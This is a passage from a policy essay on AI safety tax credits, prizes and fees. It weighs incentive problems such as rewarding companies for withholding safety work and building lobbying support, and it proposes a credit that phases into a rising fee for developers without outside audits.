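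Tailoring a proposal to what is politically feasible can also weaken it. The 2025 draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's article included "escalating tax penalties for non-compliance", according to the summary in TaxProf Blog's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025). The published abstract lists no such penalties and proposes only to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers. In the meantime, California and New York both enacted fines.

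Arbel's better argument is that even a government with the votes for a strict law wouldn't yet know which precautions to require. Payments could help developers find out which work. Once several developers adopted a practice, courts could treat it as the reasonable care that negligence law expects of everyone. Arbel's example is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo made standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars.

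But Volvo developed the belt without a government payment, so the example shows that a voluntary practice can lead to a rule, not that a subsidy is needed. Arbel also points to the safety body that American nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Those companies already needed federal licenses and had good reason to expect stricter regulation, so the threat of penalties may have mattered as much as their safety culture.

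A credit for developers would by itself leave existing charges in place. If Congress also overrode state AI laws, it would remove most of those charges. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Paying as giving in to blackmail

Galle rejects the idea that governments should pay whenever politics blocks a charge. He compares paying to giving in to blackmail, because it rewards companies for making the problem worse or holding back something the public needs, which gives them a reason to do it again.

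A small credit would give developers only a weak reason to hold back safety work. Suppose Congress is considering a 25% credit on all safety spending from next year, and the bill has an even chance of passing. A developer that postponed $20 million of work until then would gain $2.5 million on average. But it would have a less reliable product for a year and might lose some of its safety researchers to a rival. If the work was part of its published framework, it could also owe a fine. Congress could remove the gain from waiting by making the credit cover work done since the bill was introduced.

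The danger is greater when the government pays developers not to do something. Suppose it pays one developer $500 million to hold back a dangerous model for six months. Other developers learn that a dangerous model can be worth $500 million unused, just as chemical companies learned that they could profit by making waste gas in order to destroy it. Each new capability would give developers something else they could be paid to withhold. A prize for the first reliable way to detect deception in a model doesn't have this problem, because making a model more dangerous wouldn't help anyone win it. A laboratory that held back its method could also lose the prize to a university.

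Galle's argument also applies to lobbying. Suppose a proposed charge would cost five developers $100 million a year each. If lawmakers drop the charge when it meets resistance, defeating it is worth $500 million a year to the industry. If they instead replace it with a credit that pays each developer $20 million a year, defeating the charge is worth $600 million a year, so developers have more reason to lobby against it. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to decide the credit separately, so that developers received the same amount whether or not the charge passed.

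### When a payment beats no policy

Mestelman's more modest, second-best case for payments is that when a tax can't pass, a subsidy only has to be better than doing nothing.

Some payments fail this test, as the earlier numerical example showed. A payment for AI safety work has a better chance of passing, since developers can make models safer without making fewer of them and, going by Gan's figures, a faster race would cancel only part of the benefit. The general discount on computing power that states already give could easily fail.

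Kohn cites work by Jon Harford showing that subsidies for pollution-control equipment can be efficient when enforcement is expensive enough. That may also apply to monitoring AI agents. A developer can hide an incident from the government but has little reason to hide a monitoring system the government helps pay for.

Being better than nothing might not make a payment popular, since most voters in Mestelman's own later simulation preferred no policy.

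Fines for AI developers also already exist, so a world with no policy is no longer the right comparison. It matters more whether a credit would make a serious charge more or less likely. Suppose a credit would have a net benefit of $70 million a year, and a well-designed charge would add another $1 billion a year. If passing the credit made the charge more than seven percentage points less likely, the public would be better off without the credit, but if it made the charge seven points more likely, the credit would be worth twice what its direct effects suggest. When the possible harm is a catastrophe, a payment's political side effects can easily matter more than the safety work it pays for.

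### Whether recipients would support later rules

In climate policy, subsidies helped create clean industries that later backed stricter rules, as Legal Planet notes. A solar company gains from a carbon tax because its competitors have to pay it.

A credit for AI developers would mostly go to the same companies that would pay any later charge, but it might still soften their opposition to one. Suppose a safety practice costs $50 million a year, and a developer has adopted it with the help of a $12.5 million annual credit. A law requiring the practice would impose no new cost on this developer, but rivals that hadn't adopted it would have to spend $50 million a year each. But if the credit ended when the requirement began, the developer might oppose the law to keep the credit. The credit should therefore end on a fixed date, whether or not a requirement follows.

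The closest equivalents to solar companies are independent auditors and companies that sell monitoring tools. They gain whenever another government requires audits or monitoring, and Illinois's law will give auditors their first guaranteed customers in January 2027. Paying for outside audits would therefore do more to build support for later rules than paying for developers' internal research.

These companies would also defend requirements that didn't work. *Regulatory Carrots and Sticks in Climate Policy* describes how the US requirement to blend corn ethanol into gasoline has survived despite overwhelming evidence that it doesn't benefit the environment. An audit industry might similarly defend expensive audits that did little to reduce risk.

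### A charge that takes over from the payment

Ending a credit on a fixed date limits the power of its defenders, but ending it too soon could discourage research that takes several years. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed ten years for its tax credit, more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. Gordon describes most tax credits as a kind of contract in which the government promises to pay anyone who takes a specified action. Congress could close the credit to new projects after three years and still honor that promise for projects already under way.

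Developers could drop the work when the credit ended if nothing replaced it. Legislators could prevent this by enacting a rising charge in the same law. Suppose a yearly outside audit costs a developer $20 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, a scheme that pays half of this cost for two years and charges developers that have no audit.

| Year | Credit for an audit | Fee for having none | Total incentive |
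|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

In the first year, only developers that expect at least $5 million in other benefits from an audit would get one. From the second year on, every developer would save money by getting one, and the incentive would keep growing after the credit ended. If six developers all got audits in the second year, the credit would cost the government $60 million, and nothing after that.

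The fee starts in the first year because a charge that nobody has started paying is easy to cancel or postpone, as happened with the US methane fee. Even a small fee requires the government to register developers, decide what counts as an audit and collect money, so raising it later only requires changing the rate. Congress could still repeal the fee, but auditors would then lose customers and audited developers would lose an advantage over careless rivals, so both would have reasons to object.

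New York has already built part of this system. It has opened a registry, and its attorney general has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers each pay a share of the regulator's cost, and the state could turn these payments into a small charge on risk by making developers without an approved audit pay twice as much as those with one. If the regulator cost $18 million a year and three of six equal developers had audits, each audited developer would pay $2 million and each of the others $4 million. The $2 million difference wouldn't cover a $20 million audit, but the legislature could increase it without creating a new tax.
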